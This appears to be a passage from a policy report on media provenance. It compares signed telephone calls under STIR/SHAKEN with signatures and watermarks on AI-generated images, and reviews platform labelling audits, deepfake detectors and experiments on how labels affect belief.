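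HTTPS works for Bores's bank customer because she already knows which site she wants. A signature on media will be similarly useful when the viewer knows whose signature to expect, as with a flood warning from a state agency or a statement from a company. It is much less useful for a bystander's video of a riot, because viewers don't expect a signature from anyone in particular, so a missing one shouldn't make them suspicious.

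Encryption alone did not make online shopping safe either. US law had capped a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50 since the 1970s, so shoppers were protected from most of the loss if a thief got hold of their card number anyway. Consumers had both protections when they learned to trust online payments, so certificates alone don't explain that trust.

### Signed telephone calls

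Telephone calls are a closer comparison, because legislators did require signing for them. They wanted to stop spoofing, in which a caller falsifies the number that appears on the recipient's phone. Some robocalls, which are automated calls with a recorded or artificial voice, are illegal, and the people who make them often use spoofing. In 2019 Congress passed the TRACED Act, which required "the speedy implementation" of technology to authenticate callers' numbers, according to a member of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (Trusty, 2026). When she made the statement in May 2026, phone companies had been deploying the resulting system, STIR/SHAKEN, for about five years.

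The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal to tighten the system for authenticating phone calls, explains how that system works. The company that puts a call on the network creates a small token containing the caller's number, the company's name and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. It signs the token and sends it with the call. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with the sender's public key and can use the grade to help decide whether to block the call or show a warning. A company needs permission from the industry-run Governance Authority to get a signing certificate.

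The grades, or attestation levels, appear below with figures from TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). TransNexus sells call-authentication software and collects data from hundreds of phone companies that use it.

| Level | What the phone company asserts | Share of calls | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (full) | It put the call on the network, can identify the customer, and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
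| B (partial) | It put the call on the network and can identify the customer, but has not verified the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C (gateway) | It has no relationship with the caller, for example because the call came from abroad, or cannot meet the conditions for A or B | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The levels are informative, since a call with an A is about a fifth as likely to be a robocall as one with a C. But A, the highest level, is also by far the most common, so on these figures about 39% of robocalls with an attestation have an A. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that 48% of illegal calls carry an A.

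Many calls arrive with no signature. According to TransNexus, 54.8% of calls reached the recipient's phone company signed in August 2026, the highest share it had seen. The figure was 38.0% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from September 2025* (2025) and 44.4% in its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*. Most of the gap comes from older parts of the telephone network rather than from companies refusing to sign. *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN* explains that these parts, which do not use internet technology, strip out the token as a call passes through, much as social media sites strip metadata from photographs. The FCC has proposed giving the owners of these networks two years to upgrade or adopt an alternative. TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately route calls over old equipment to remove their own names from the calls.

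Signing is far more common between large phone carriers than between small ones. TNS, a firm that sells robocall protection to carriers, found that 85% of traffic between the seven top carriers was signed in 2025, compared with 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones (TNS, 2026). It had reported the same 85% between the top carriers for 2023 (TNS, 2024). The figure did not rise in those two years, even though these companies had a legal duty to sign and the money and expertise to do it. If s were 85% in the earlier formula, most unsigned items would still be genuine.

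### Why valid signatures accompanied illegal calls

False attestations have damaged the system's reputation more than missing ones have. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received calls that used a deepfake of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. The FCC found that Lingo Telecom had given 3,978 of these calls an A-level attestation, although the caller had spoofed the number. The cryptography worked correctly, so these false attestations carried valid signatures.

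Such errors are common. The FCC cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls carried an A or a B. The error is even clearer when a call with an A comes from an invalid number, because nobody can have the right to use a number that does not exist. TNS reported that in the first half of 2025 certain top carriers gave an A to around 8% of their calls from invalid numbers, while other carriers gave an A to 57% of theirs.

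The FCC's explanation is largely about incentives. A phone company earns money by carrying calls, so it may prefer not to look closely at a customer who makes a great many. In August 2026 the ten companies whose signed traffic contained the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71% of their calls. The Governance Authority could have excluded companies like these, but it told the FCC that the only permanent revocations of signing permission it had made on its own initiative were for unpaid fees or missing revenue data. As far as the FCC knew, it had never removed a certification authority. The FCC had already concluded in 2022 that the system was effective as designed but that its benefits depended on phone companies applying the standards properly. The system lacked the kind of enforcement that browser makers used against DigiNotar.

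American regulators therefore added other duties to signing. Phone companies must take steps to know their customers and the companies that send them traffic. They must file a robocall prevention plan in a public database and may accept calls only from companies listed there. They must also block certain illegal calls and help trace suspicious ones to their source within 24 hours of a request. Telecompaper's *FCC blocks eight providers for robocall traceback violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCC ordered all American phone companies to stop accepting traffic from eight companies that had ignored such requests.

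The FCC (2025) said robocallers had evaded both signing and tracing by using internet phone companies with direct access to telephone numbers, and it made such access conditional on further certifications. In November 2026, the FCC barred three Chinese carriers from direct access altogether (Mack, 2026, *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). Its May 2026 proposal would go further by writing the conditions for each attestation level into its own rules, forbidding companies to accept unsigned calls over internet networks, and making the Governance Authority vet applicants properly.

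Signing helps these stricter rules work. The token identifies the company that signed a call, which makes tracing easier, and the attestation level feeds into the software that decides which calls to block. Tracing carriers and cutting them off can be effective because the worst traffic is concentrated among a few of them. ZipDX, a conferencing company that studies robocalls, told the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed. Signing and enforcement look like complements here, because signing achieved little against determined robocallers when nobody punished false signatures, and enforcers would have more trouble finding those robocallers without it.

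The effect of the whole package is less certain. In Compliance's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report* reports a total of 906,622 informal complaints to the FCC over the five years to 2024, and calls this a significant decrease. But complaints can also fall because people stop bothering to report calls, and blocking expanded over the same period as signing, so the figure cannot isolate the effect of signatures. Americans still received just over 4.25 billion robocalls, legal and illegal, in one month, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026).

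Media signatures will probably involve less false attestation than telephone signatures, but they will be missing more often. The Pixel's security chip signs what the sensor recorded, and Google earns nothing from signing fakes, whereas a phone company vouches for paying customers about whom it may know very little. There are also few camera makers, while the FCC's database lists 10,872 phone companies. But every call to an American number must pass through companies that the FCC can disconnect. A deepfake can travel by email, messaging app or memory stick, and no regulator can order the whole internet to refuse unsigned pictures.

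### Fraud by cloned voice or face

Fraud should be a favourable case for Andreessen, because it works only if the victim believes the fake. It is also common. TNS found that 54% of Americans personally know someone who has lost money to an imposter scam, though most such scams need no AI. The best-known deepfake case took place in Hong Kong in early 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recounts that a multinational company lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call on which every other participant was a fake version of a real person. One, posing as the chief financial officer, ordered money transfers. The fraudsters had made the fakes from publicly available footage. The company, later identified as the engineering firm Arup, learned of the fraud after the employee checked with head office, by which time the money had gone.

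Signing all its own videos would not have helped Arup, because the fraudsters only needed to copy the executives' faces and voices, which a signature does not prevent. Marks on AI output would have helped only if the fraudsters had used a generator that added them, the marks had survived the compression of a live call, and the employee's software had checked for them.

Suppose instead that every camera on the call had signed its video as it was sent. The meeting service would have had to preserve those signatures while compressing and resizing the video, or check them and add its own. Even then, the fraudsters could have pointed a signing camera at a screen playing the deepfake. Missing signatures might have alarmed the employee, but only if signatures had appeared on every other call.

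Authenticating the participants would have been more useful. The meeting software could have checked whether the chief financial officer had joined from his company account, which the fraudsters could not have used without stealing his credentials. But a signature would have been most useful on the payment itself. If Arup's bank had required cryptographic approval from the chief financial officer's own device for large transfers, a convincing video of him would not have been enough to get the money sent. Signatures can therefore do a lot to prevent this kind of fraud, but mostly by removing the need to judge whether a video is authentic.

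Ordinary phone calls raise a similar problem. STIR/SHAKEN authenticates the caller's number, not the voice. If a fraudster with a clone of a daughter's voice spoofs her number, the phone company might show a warning because the call lacks an A, the highest attestation level. But the fraudster can call from his own number, which his phone company can truthfully attest, and say that the daughter has lost her phone. TNS estimates that more than 15% of calls tagged as spam in its data were linked to SIM farms, equipment that places huge numbers of calls through real SIM cards, often to disguise foreign calls as local ones. Another proposal, described in the Federal Register (2025), would require phone companies to send a verified name or other identity information whenever they show a customer that a call has an A. This would help against a stranger posing as a bank, but much less against one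 posing as a relative who has borrowed a friend's phone.

Whether a call may legally use an artificial voice is a separate question from whether it is correctly signed. In October 2026 the FCC was considering a request to loosen its rules on political robocalls, including those with AI-generated voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). A correctly signed call could contain such a voice whether or not the FCC loosens the rules.

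The main alternatives are checks on the payment. The simplest is a call-back, in which the person who receives an instruction hangs up and rings the supposed sender on a number they already have. This works however good the deepfake is, because the fraudster does not control where the new call goes unless he has also hijacked the number. The Hong Kong employee reportedly suspected the first message, which mentioned a secret transaction, but the video call removed those doubts. A call to the chief financial officer's usual number would very probably have exposed the fraud before the first transfer. Fraudsters discourage call-backs by insisting on secrecy and urgency, so a company needs a call-back rule that staff cannot waive under pressure from someone who looks like their boss. A frightened parent has no such rule to follow unless the family has agreed on one.

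A payment delay can work even if the victim suspects nothing when making the payment, because it gives them time to talk to someone and the bank time to ask questions. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This prevents the loss only if somebody discovers the fraud before the delay ends, and it inconveniences honest customers whose payments look odd. Longer delays would catch more fraud but would also hold up more legitimate payments, such as those for house purchases.

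Reimbursement rules apply when prevention has failed. In the same month, Britain began requiring banks to refund most victims whom fraudsters trick into sending domestic bank transfers, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost. The refund itself only moves the loss from the customer to the banks, but the rule helps prevent fraud by giving both banks a financial reason to stop suspicious payments and close fraudsters' accounts. American phone companies lacked that incentive when they signed illegal calls. Refunds may also make some customers less careful. The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and charities, so a company of Arup's size could not have claimed, and the cap would have covered less than half a per cent of its loss. American law generally gives victims less, because its protection for electronic transfers covers payments a thief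 makes without permission, but usually not those a deceived customer makes personally.

Call-backs, delays and reimbursement have the advantages that attract Andreessen to signing. They restrict no speech, and they work without anyone having to spot the fake or judge whether a video is harmful. They also protect people against impostors who use no AI. For preventing payment fraud, call-backs and signed video are closer to substitutes than to complements, but it is mainly call-backs that can replace signatures. A company that always calls back before paying has little need for a signature on the video, while one that relies on signatures must still call back whenever a signature is missing.

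## How much synthetic media reaches viewers with a mark they can see?

A label can protect people from deception only if they see it. In August 2026, researchers searched four large platforms for posts on sensitive subjects such as war and elections, and found labels on 33% of the deepfakes they identified. The following month they posted files straight from popular AI generators, and the platforms labelled 61% of them. That rate is higher than in earlier tests of the same kind, though the methods differ. The gap between the two rates suggests that much of the synthetic media in circulation has lost its marks or never had any.

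### Four steps from generator to viewer

Before a viewer learns from a mark that an image is synthetic, the tool that made the image must add the mark, and the mark must survive until someone posts the file. The platform must then read the mark and display a label, and the viewer must notice the label. Suppose that tools mark 60% of synthetic images, that half of those still have the mark when someone posts them, that platforms label 30% of the ones that do, and that viewers notice half of the labels. The share of synthetic images that viewers recognise in this way is then 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 4.5%. (Each rate covers only the images that got through the previous step, so the multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent.)

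With these invented rates, a law that made every tool mark its output would raise the share of synthetic images that reach viewers with a visible label only to 7.5%. A law that made platforms label every marked file would raise it to 15%. But the average over all synthetic images is a poor guide to the most harmful ones, because someone who intends to deceive can choose a tool that adds no mark. None of that person's images would then reach viewers with a label, however well the platforms perform.

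### Which generators add marks

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) provide the best baseline from before the mandates in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They tested 50 widely used image generators, asking most of them for a fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's, and checked the results for metadata and watermarks. Nineteen generators (38%) added a machine-readable mark, though five of these marked only some images. Nine (18%) put a visible label on the picture. Five of the nine let users switch the label off, for instance by paying for a subscription, and the other four (8% of the total) did not.

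These figures are shares of generators, not of images. Eight of the ten companies that ran their own models marked their output, including the makers of ChatGPT and Gemini. These products probably generated far more images than the small phone apps that made up much of the sample, so the share of AI images with a mark was probably above 38%. However, most of the marks were easy to lose. Twelve generators used metadata and only eight used an invisible watermark. *AI Watermarking* (2026) lists only Google, Meta and Amazon as having deployed invisible watermarks by September 2025, although Rijsbosch and colleagues had already found one in Stability AI's DreamStudio.

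By September 2026, popular tools normally marked their output. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, used ten of these tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. Fifteen carried a machine-readable signal, and the other two, both from Luma, had only a visible watermark. The mandates do not fully explain this, because several of the companies had marked their output voluntarily and the European duty did not yet apply to existing systems.

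Open-weight models remain the largest gap. In the 2025 survey, only two of the ten tools on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, marked any images. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had built a watermark into some of their open models, but the researchers could not find it in many of the apps that used those companies' models. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to carry no marks, and expect people to increasingly make content offline on their own devices. The figure of 15 out of 17 therefore applies to someone who uses a popular product as its maker intended, and is almost no evidence of how often a determined deceiver's content would be marked.

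The laws also require providers to let people check for marks. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, worked with WITNESS to examine 13 large providers after the August deadline. Seven appeared to have no public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that Google's detector missed a Google AI image when someone photographed it on a screen, that OpenAI's did not accept video, and that Reuters found Meta's failed to recognise some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that its tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal.

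### What platforms do with marked files

Whether a mark survives until posting depends on its type. Software often strips metadata by accident, as Gowal and colleagues point out. Watermarks last better, at least in images and videos. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) generated five watermarked samples each of text, audio, images and video, then altered each sample in two ordinary ways, such as paraphrasing a text, changing the speed of an audio clip or compressing an image. The watermark remained detectable in 19 of the 20 altered images and videos, but in only 1 of the 20 altered texts and audio clips. The samples are tiny and open models stood in for some commercial products, so the contrast between media is more reliable than the exact rates. People can also deliberately remove marks, forge them, or make two marks on the same file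 contradict each other.

Auditors have measured how often platforms label AI-made media by posting files they know to be AI-made and counting the labels. In The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), only one of the eight apps told users that the video was fake. Indicator posted 516 AI images and videos on five platforms in the autumn of 2025, and 169 of them (33%) received a label. Google and Meta regularly failed to label the output of their own generators. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, every platform except Instagram had improved. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues then posted their 17 files in September, where each platform's formats allowed, and found labels on 36 of the 59 posts.

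| Platform | Share labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Share labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About 50% | 63% |

Instagram's large apparent improvement calls for some caution, because the two audits used different generators and the later one posted only 17 files there, all from one new account. Still, when the marks are intact, platforms can clearly do much better than they did in 2025.

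Many of the misses in March occurred because platforms could not read the format in which generators had recorded AI origin. According to IPTC, Meta used ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google used C2PA manifests. Instagram seemed to read only the photo metadata, and LinkedIn only C2PA. Pinterest read both, but could not interpret the more complex version of C2PA that Google used. IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places. This would take them little effort and would help even if platforms changed nothing. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found only nine that said they look for such embedded signals.

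Platforms usually remove a file's metadata when someone posts it, even if they have read the metadata first. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues downloaded their own posts and found that most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently attached a new mark recording its own label. So when someone saves a deepfake from one app and posts it on another, the second platform can often read only a watermark, if there is one. From January 2027, California will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data.

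### Deepfakes already in circulation

Test uploads show what happens to cooperative users. To find out what viewers encounter, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in late August 2026. They examined 500 by hand, 400 of which came from searches for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump". They judged 43 of those 400 to be deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) carried a platform label. With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could easily be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

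The coders counted a post as synthetic only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they had classed as genuine or unclear turned out to carry AI labels. The 33% rate probably overstates what marks achieved, because some labels did not result from marks. On Instagram and TikTok, creators had added roughly 40% of the labels in the full collection. The rate is also not clearly higher than earlier ones. The researchers cite a June 2025 audit by AI Forensics, a European non-profit, which found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's top search results and under a quarter of that in Instagram's, though the audit counted AI hashtags as labels and did not concentrate on sensitive subjects.

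Even when a platform applies a label, viewers may have to open a description to see it. TikTok and X displayed all of their labels directly, but Instagram did so for only 60% and YouTube for 82%. Weighted by how often each platform applied labels, the overall share displayed directly was nearly 80%.

Measured values can now replace most of the invented ones. The 33% covers the first three steps together, from the generator to the platform's label. Multiplying by 0.8 for labels in plain view gives about 26%. None of these audits measured how many viewers notice a label, so the last rate is still a guess. If half do, viewers recognise about 13% of deepfakes on sensitive subjects from a label. The same calculation for files posted straight from a popular generator (0.61 × 0.8 × 0.5) gives about 24%. Both results are well above 4.5%, but most viewers would still not learn from a label that what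 they are seeing is synthetic.

Visible disclosure looks rarer in advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports a study in which the company Resemble AI ran its detector on 37,768 images and videos from Facebook and Instagram advertisements. The detector flagged 3,379 files, and the advertisement's text mentioned AI for only two of them. The company checked 971 files for provenance metadata and found none, though this may reflect Meta's processing rather than the advertisers' choice of tools. Resemble sells detection software, so it has an interest in alarming results, and a detector that wrongly flagged 2% of genuine files would account for about 700 of the 3,379. But errors of that size could not explain why almost none of the flagged advertisements mentioned AI.

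Platforms can pressure creators to label AI content. On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI content that creators had not labelled (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). This goes further than a disclosure rule because creators who don't label their content lose reach. It could increase the share of AI content with labels and reduce the audience for the rest, but it works only when Instagram can recognise unlabelled AI content. The company admits that its systems will make mistakes and lets creators ask for a review.

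### When software can be confident in a mark

A platform that finds a mark also has to decide whether to believe it. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results that a checker might get from a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint, allowing for errors and attacks. They would give only 20 of the combinations the status of "high confidence", and these come down to two routes:

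1. The file has a manifest with a valid signature from a trusted signer, and the hash in the manifest matches the file.
2. The file has lost its manifest, but a watermark leads the checker to a stored copy of the manifest, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

On the second route, a screenshot or a compressed copy may keep its watermark and so lead the checker to the right manifest, but its hash will no longer match. Young and colleagues treat that result as low confidence, because somebody may have changed the picture in a way that matters, and they recommend that tools for the public normally show only high-confidence results. Following this advice would reduce false labels but also withhold labels from many ordinary reposts of AI images. They acknowledge the trade-off between showing a few reliable results and many doubtful ones. For a wholly synthetic image, a watermark alone may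 well be enough to justify a cautious label. The case for withholding a label is much stronger for a real photograph with one small AI edit, because a bare "AI" label could discredit it.

Even with a perfect match, the statements in the manifest are only as reliable as the computer that wrote and signed them. In a data centre, the company that runs the signing service controls the machines and has a strong incentive to protect them. On an ordinary computer, the owner has administrator powers, so can alter any program, including the one that writes the manifest. A security chip may stop the owner from copying the signing key, but does much less to stop an unauthorised program from using it. Young and colleagues therefore conclude that a conventional offline device cannot provide high-confidence provenance.

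Phones are easier to secure than personal computers, because Android and iOS isolate apps from one another and support checks like the ones Google makes before it certifies a Pixel's keys. Expensive cameras may contain secure chips, but cheap ones usually do not. C2PA has begun to record these differences as security levels in its certificates, but when Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026, it had not decided how to show them to viewers. Society cannot simply require recordings to be signed online, because some of those that most need to be believed come from places where the internet is unreliable or the authorities have cut it off.

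All signatures also depend on the underlying cryptography. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, so nobody outside the small group with access to the findings can tell whether provenance signatures are affected.

### What a missing mark means

Most files that people see have no mark, so it matters what they can infer from a missing mark. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an unmarked picture is fake are the odds before checking for a mark, multiplied by the chance that a fake would lack one and divided by the chance that a real picture would lack one.

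Suppose one picture in five in a feed is AI-made, so the odds that any given picture is AI-made are 0.25. Forgeries aside, real pictures never carry an AI label, so a missing label multiplies those odds by the share of AI pictures that are unlabelled. If a third of AI pictures have a visible label, the odds for an unlabelled picture are 0.25 × 0.67, or about 0.17, which is a probability of 14%. If 90% have one, the probability falls to about 2%. A missing label would then be quite reassuring about pictures in general, but not about deliberate deception, because deceivers avoid labels. If only 5% of deceptive fakes carry a label, its absence multiplies the odds of deception by 0.95, so the viewer learns almost nothing from it.

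Camera signatures mark genuine media, not synthetic media. A missing signature is strong evidence of a fake only if nearly all genuine items carry one, as the earlier calculation for videos showed, and if signatures survive until the viewer receives the file. If 5% of the pictures a news desk receives under an agency's name are fake, 1% of fakes carry a trusted signature, and the agency's cameras sign 98% of real pictures, a missing signature raises the probability of a fake from 5% to 72%. If the pictures reach the desk through an app that strips nine in ten signatures, a missing signature raises it only to about 5.5%.

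The desk should be suspicious of a missing signature only if it had good reason to expect one and the signature had a good chance of reaching it. Katz reaches a similar view about evidence in court. Susser and colleagues are more pessimistic about platforms. To deter people from removing metadata, a platform would have to treat missing metadata as suspicious, which makes sense only if both real and synthetic content carry it. They think this assumes a stable, centralised environment without adversaries, which does not describe social media.

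Too few cameras sign their photographs for viewers to expect a signature on a genuine one. Leica's M11-P was the first camera with Content Credentials built in, and Sony, Canon and Nikon have since added them to some models, though Nikon had to revoke its certificates. Google's Pixel 10 phone signs photographs by default. As of 13 August 2026, Apple had not committed to C2PA or publicly explained its absence, which Katz that day called the most consequential gap. Because so many people use iPhones, an unsigned photograph from a member of the public will remain unremarkable until Apple joins and its customers replace their phones. California's requirements for new devices will put pressure on Apple to act by 2028.

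Universal signing would also have a drawback. Young and colleagues worry that as signatures become familiar, viewers may dismiss genuine recordings that lack them, such as footage of atrocities from people without the right equipment. WITNESS insists that "the right to remain unverified" matters as much as the ability to verify.

### Detection software for unmarked content

Detection software doesn't need a mark or the cooperation of whoever made the file, so it is often the only technical option for content from open-weight models. Young and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's own detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Research they cite found that off-the-shelf detectors of AI images had precision below 70% on difficult test sets. Deliberate attacks have reduced the share of deepfakes that some detectors catch to below 30%. In Microsoft's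 experiments, training a detector on such attacks cut the success rate of one type from 41% to 2%, but attackers can then look for new attacks.

When fakes are rare, a large share of a detector's warnings can also be false, even if it is 95% accurate. Suppose 5% of the images on a platform are AI-made, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of the fakes and 95% of the real images. Out of 10,000 images, it will flag 475 of the 500 fakes and 475 of the 9,500 real ones, so half of its warnings will be false.

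AI detectors vary in accuracy when tested on real material. In the spring of 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, ran 15 authentic photographs related to the war between the United States and Iran through five detectors. Two detectors made no mistakes, while one called six of the photographs AI-generated. Such false alarms can do damage by giving people a technical-looking reason to dismiss evidence of what happened in a war. In a New York Times test, reported in The Star's *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026), detectors were better at recognising real images than fake ones. WITNESS adds that detectors work less well for some faces, languages and contexts, so an average can hide poor performance for particular groups.

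Young and colleagues describe a paradox in which people trust a detector more as it improves, so the fakes it still misses become more dangerous. They would reserve detectors mainly for forensic experts who know how the tools fail, and for cases where the marks are missing.

Platforms have begun to use detection more widely. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found that the share of its videos with AI labels rose sharply among those uploaded from July onwards. Creators can remove a label based only on this system, but not one based on a more reliable signal such as C2PA metadata. This lets honest creators correct false labels, but someone trying to deceive viewers can just as easily remove a correct label if they used a generator that doesn't mark its output.

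## Do labels change what people believe?

Labels make people less likely to believe synthetic images and videos, but not by enough to undo the deception. When researchers warned viewers that a video was a deepfake, about half still relied on it to judge the person it showed. Labelling an image only as AI-generated modestly lowers belief in it and barely changes whether people say they would share it. Some experiments also find that labelling some items in a feed makes the unlabelled items, including any fakes, look slightly more genuine.

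Noticing a label, judging how content was made, believing a claim and sharing it are different outcomes, and a label can change one without changing the next. Suppose a platform puts an AI label under a fake picture of a flooded street. A viewer may miss the label, or notice it and still doubt that AI made the picture. Even if she accepts that AI made it, she may believe that the street flooded, since people also illustrate true stories with AI images. She may also share the picture whatever she believes, because it is striking or suits her politics.

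Researchers know least about whether people notice labels, because they usually want participants to see them. Even so, some participants in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein et al., 2025) admitted that they had missed a small banner below an image at first glance. In the focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2025), many of the 18 European and American participants had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them. Labels will probably have less effect in a real feed, where people spend a few seconds on each post, than in an experiment.

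### Labels on misleading images

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading, such as one of Donald Trump confronting police officers during an arrest. The post had either no label or one of several labels. Participants said how likely they were to share or like the post, did some unrelated tasks, and then rated how much they believed its claim.

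Labels of all kinds reduced belief, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.25 takes someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 40th percentile. In the first experiment, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief by 0.14, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. The largest reduction in the second experiment, 0.34, came from a label saying the image was AI-generated and could mislead people.

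Wording mattered more for sharing. "AI-Generated" had no significant effect on willingness to share in either experiment, while "False", "Manipulated" and "Artificial" reduced it in the first. Both experiments measured stated intentions about a single post, and most labels had smaller effects on sharing in the second. Every image was misleading, so the experiments could not measure how labels affect responses to harmless AI images or real photographs.

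In April 2025, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, 2026) showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-generated or AI-altered images, and asked whether the events had happened. One group saw no labels. The other two saw labels on three of the six AI images, headed "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Labels reduced belief in the events by about 0.27 standard deviations, close to the American result. The participants had a mean age of 31 and most had a degree, so the figure may not hold for the wider population.

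### "Made with AI" and "misleading"

Wittenberg and colleagues distinguish process labels, which describe how content was made, from harm labels, which warn that it could deceive. "AI-generated" is a process label, so it can accurately describe an honest illustration or a joke as well as a deceptive picture. Calling a picture "misleading" is a judgement about what it leads people to believe, and can apply even to an unedited photograph if its caption is false.

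In 2024 Meta began to put the label "Made with AI" on pictures whose metadata showed the use of AI tools. Photographers complained that it appeared on real photographs they had merely retouched. The label was accurate about the process, since AI had played some part, but many viewers would take it to mean that the scene was invented. In July 2024 Meta changed the wording to "AI info", which users can tap for details. The new wording is less unfair to photographers, but it also gives viewers less warning when a picture really is a fabrication.

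The metadata was correct in Meta's case, so better detection would not have solved the problem. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) argues that the deciding factor is whether AI materially changes what the content communicates. It also argues that edits such as beauty filters, extended backgrounds and face swaps need finer categories than "real" and "fake". Labelling on that basis would need a record of what the AI changed, which the European Code of Practice encourages but does not require.

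People nevertheless treat process labels as judgments about whether content is true. Participants in the American experiments said that every label, including "AI-Generated", had helped them at least somewhat to tell whether the content was true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that British and American participants doubted headlines with an AI label even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Participants assumed that AI had produced the whole article. This tendency helps when the labelled content is fake, but it penalises people who honestly disclose minor uses of AI.

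The distinction also limits what a provenance mandate can do. Platforms can use a provenance mark to apply a process label automatically to files that AI generated or edited, but the mark does not show whether a picture misrepresents events. Somebody has to check the facts before applying a label such as "False", so a mandate cannot by itself supply the labels that most clearly discouraged sharing.

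### Deepfake videos that viewers know are fake

Video is a harder test for labels, because seeing someone confess is vivid evidence. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made their own videos so that nobody would have seen them before. In the first two experiments, with 175 and 275 Americans, a fictional local official admits in a bar that he took a bribe. In the third, with 223 people in Britain, a fictional vegan influencer confesses to eating meat. Some participants first read a specific warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others read a generic warning that deepfakes exist, and the rest got no warning. A control group in the first two experiments saw the official's video with the confession drowned out by a slot machine.

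The table gives the share of participants who thought the person guilty and cited the video as a reason. In the second experiment's control group, the share was 10%.

| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake (second experiment) | 87% | 63% | 47% |
| Official, real | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Influencer, deepfake (third experiment) | 88% | Not tested | 56% |
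| Influencer, real | 83% | Not tested | 79% |

The specific warning reduced the deepfake's influence by about half. Without the warning, the deepfake of the official raised the share of people who relied on the video by 76 percentage points above the control group. With it, the increase was 37 points. (Average ratings of guilt suggest a reduction of about 60%.) Disbelief in the warning does not explain the effect that remained. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning agreed that the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to conclude that the official was guilty.

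One reason for caution is that the official is fictional, so some participants may have treated his confession as part of a story they were supposed to accept. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. The groups in the second experiment were also small, with 34 to 48 people each.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with larger groups, reached a similar result in two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. The warning, which appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and its content was therefore likely to be false. It reduced belief in the politician's guilt, but participants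 who read it still thought him guiltier than those who never saw the video did.

Spearing and colleagues also varied how credible the witness seemed. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. With the hostile introduction and the warning, the video still had about half the effect it had with the flattering introduction and no warning. One explanation is that people dislike gaps in a story. The warning removed the only suspect without supplying another, so participants may have gone back to the accusation. If so, a correction that explains what really happened should work better than a label, but software that reads marks cannot write that explanation.

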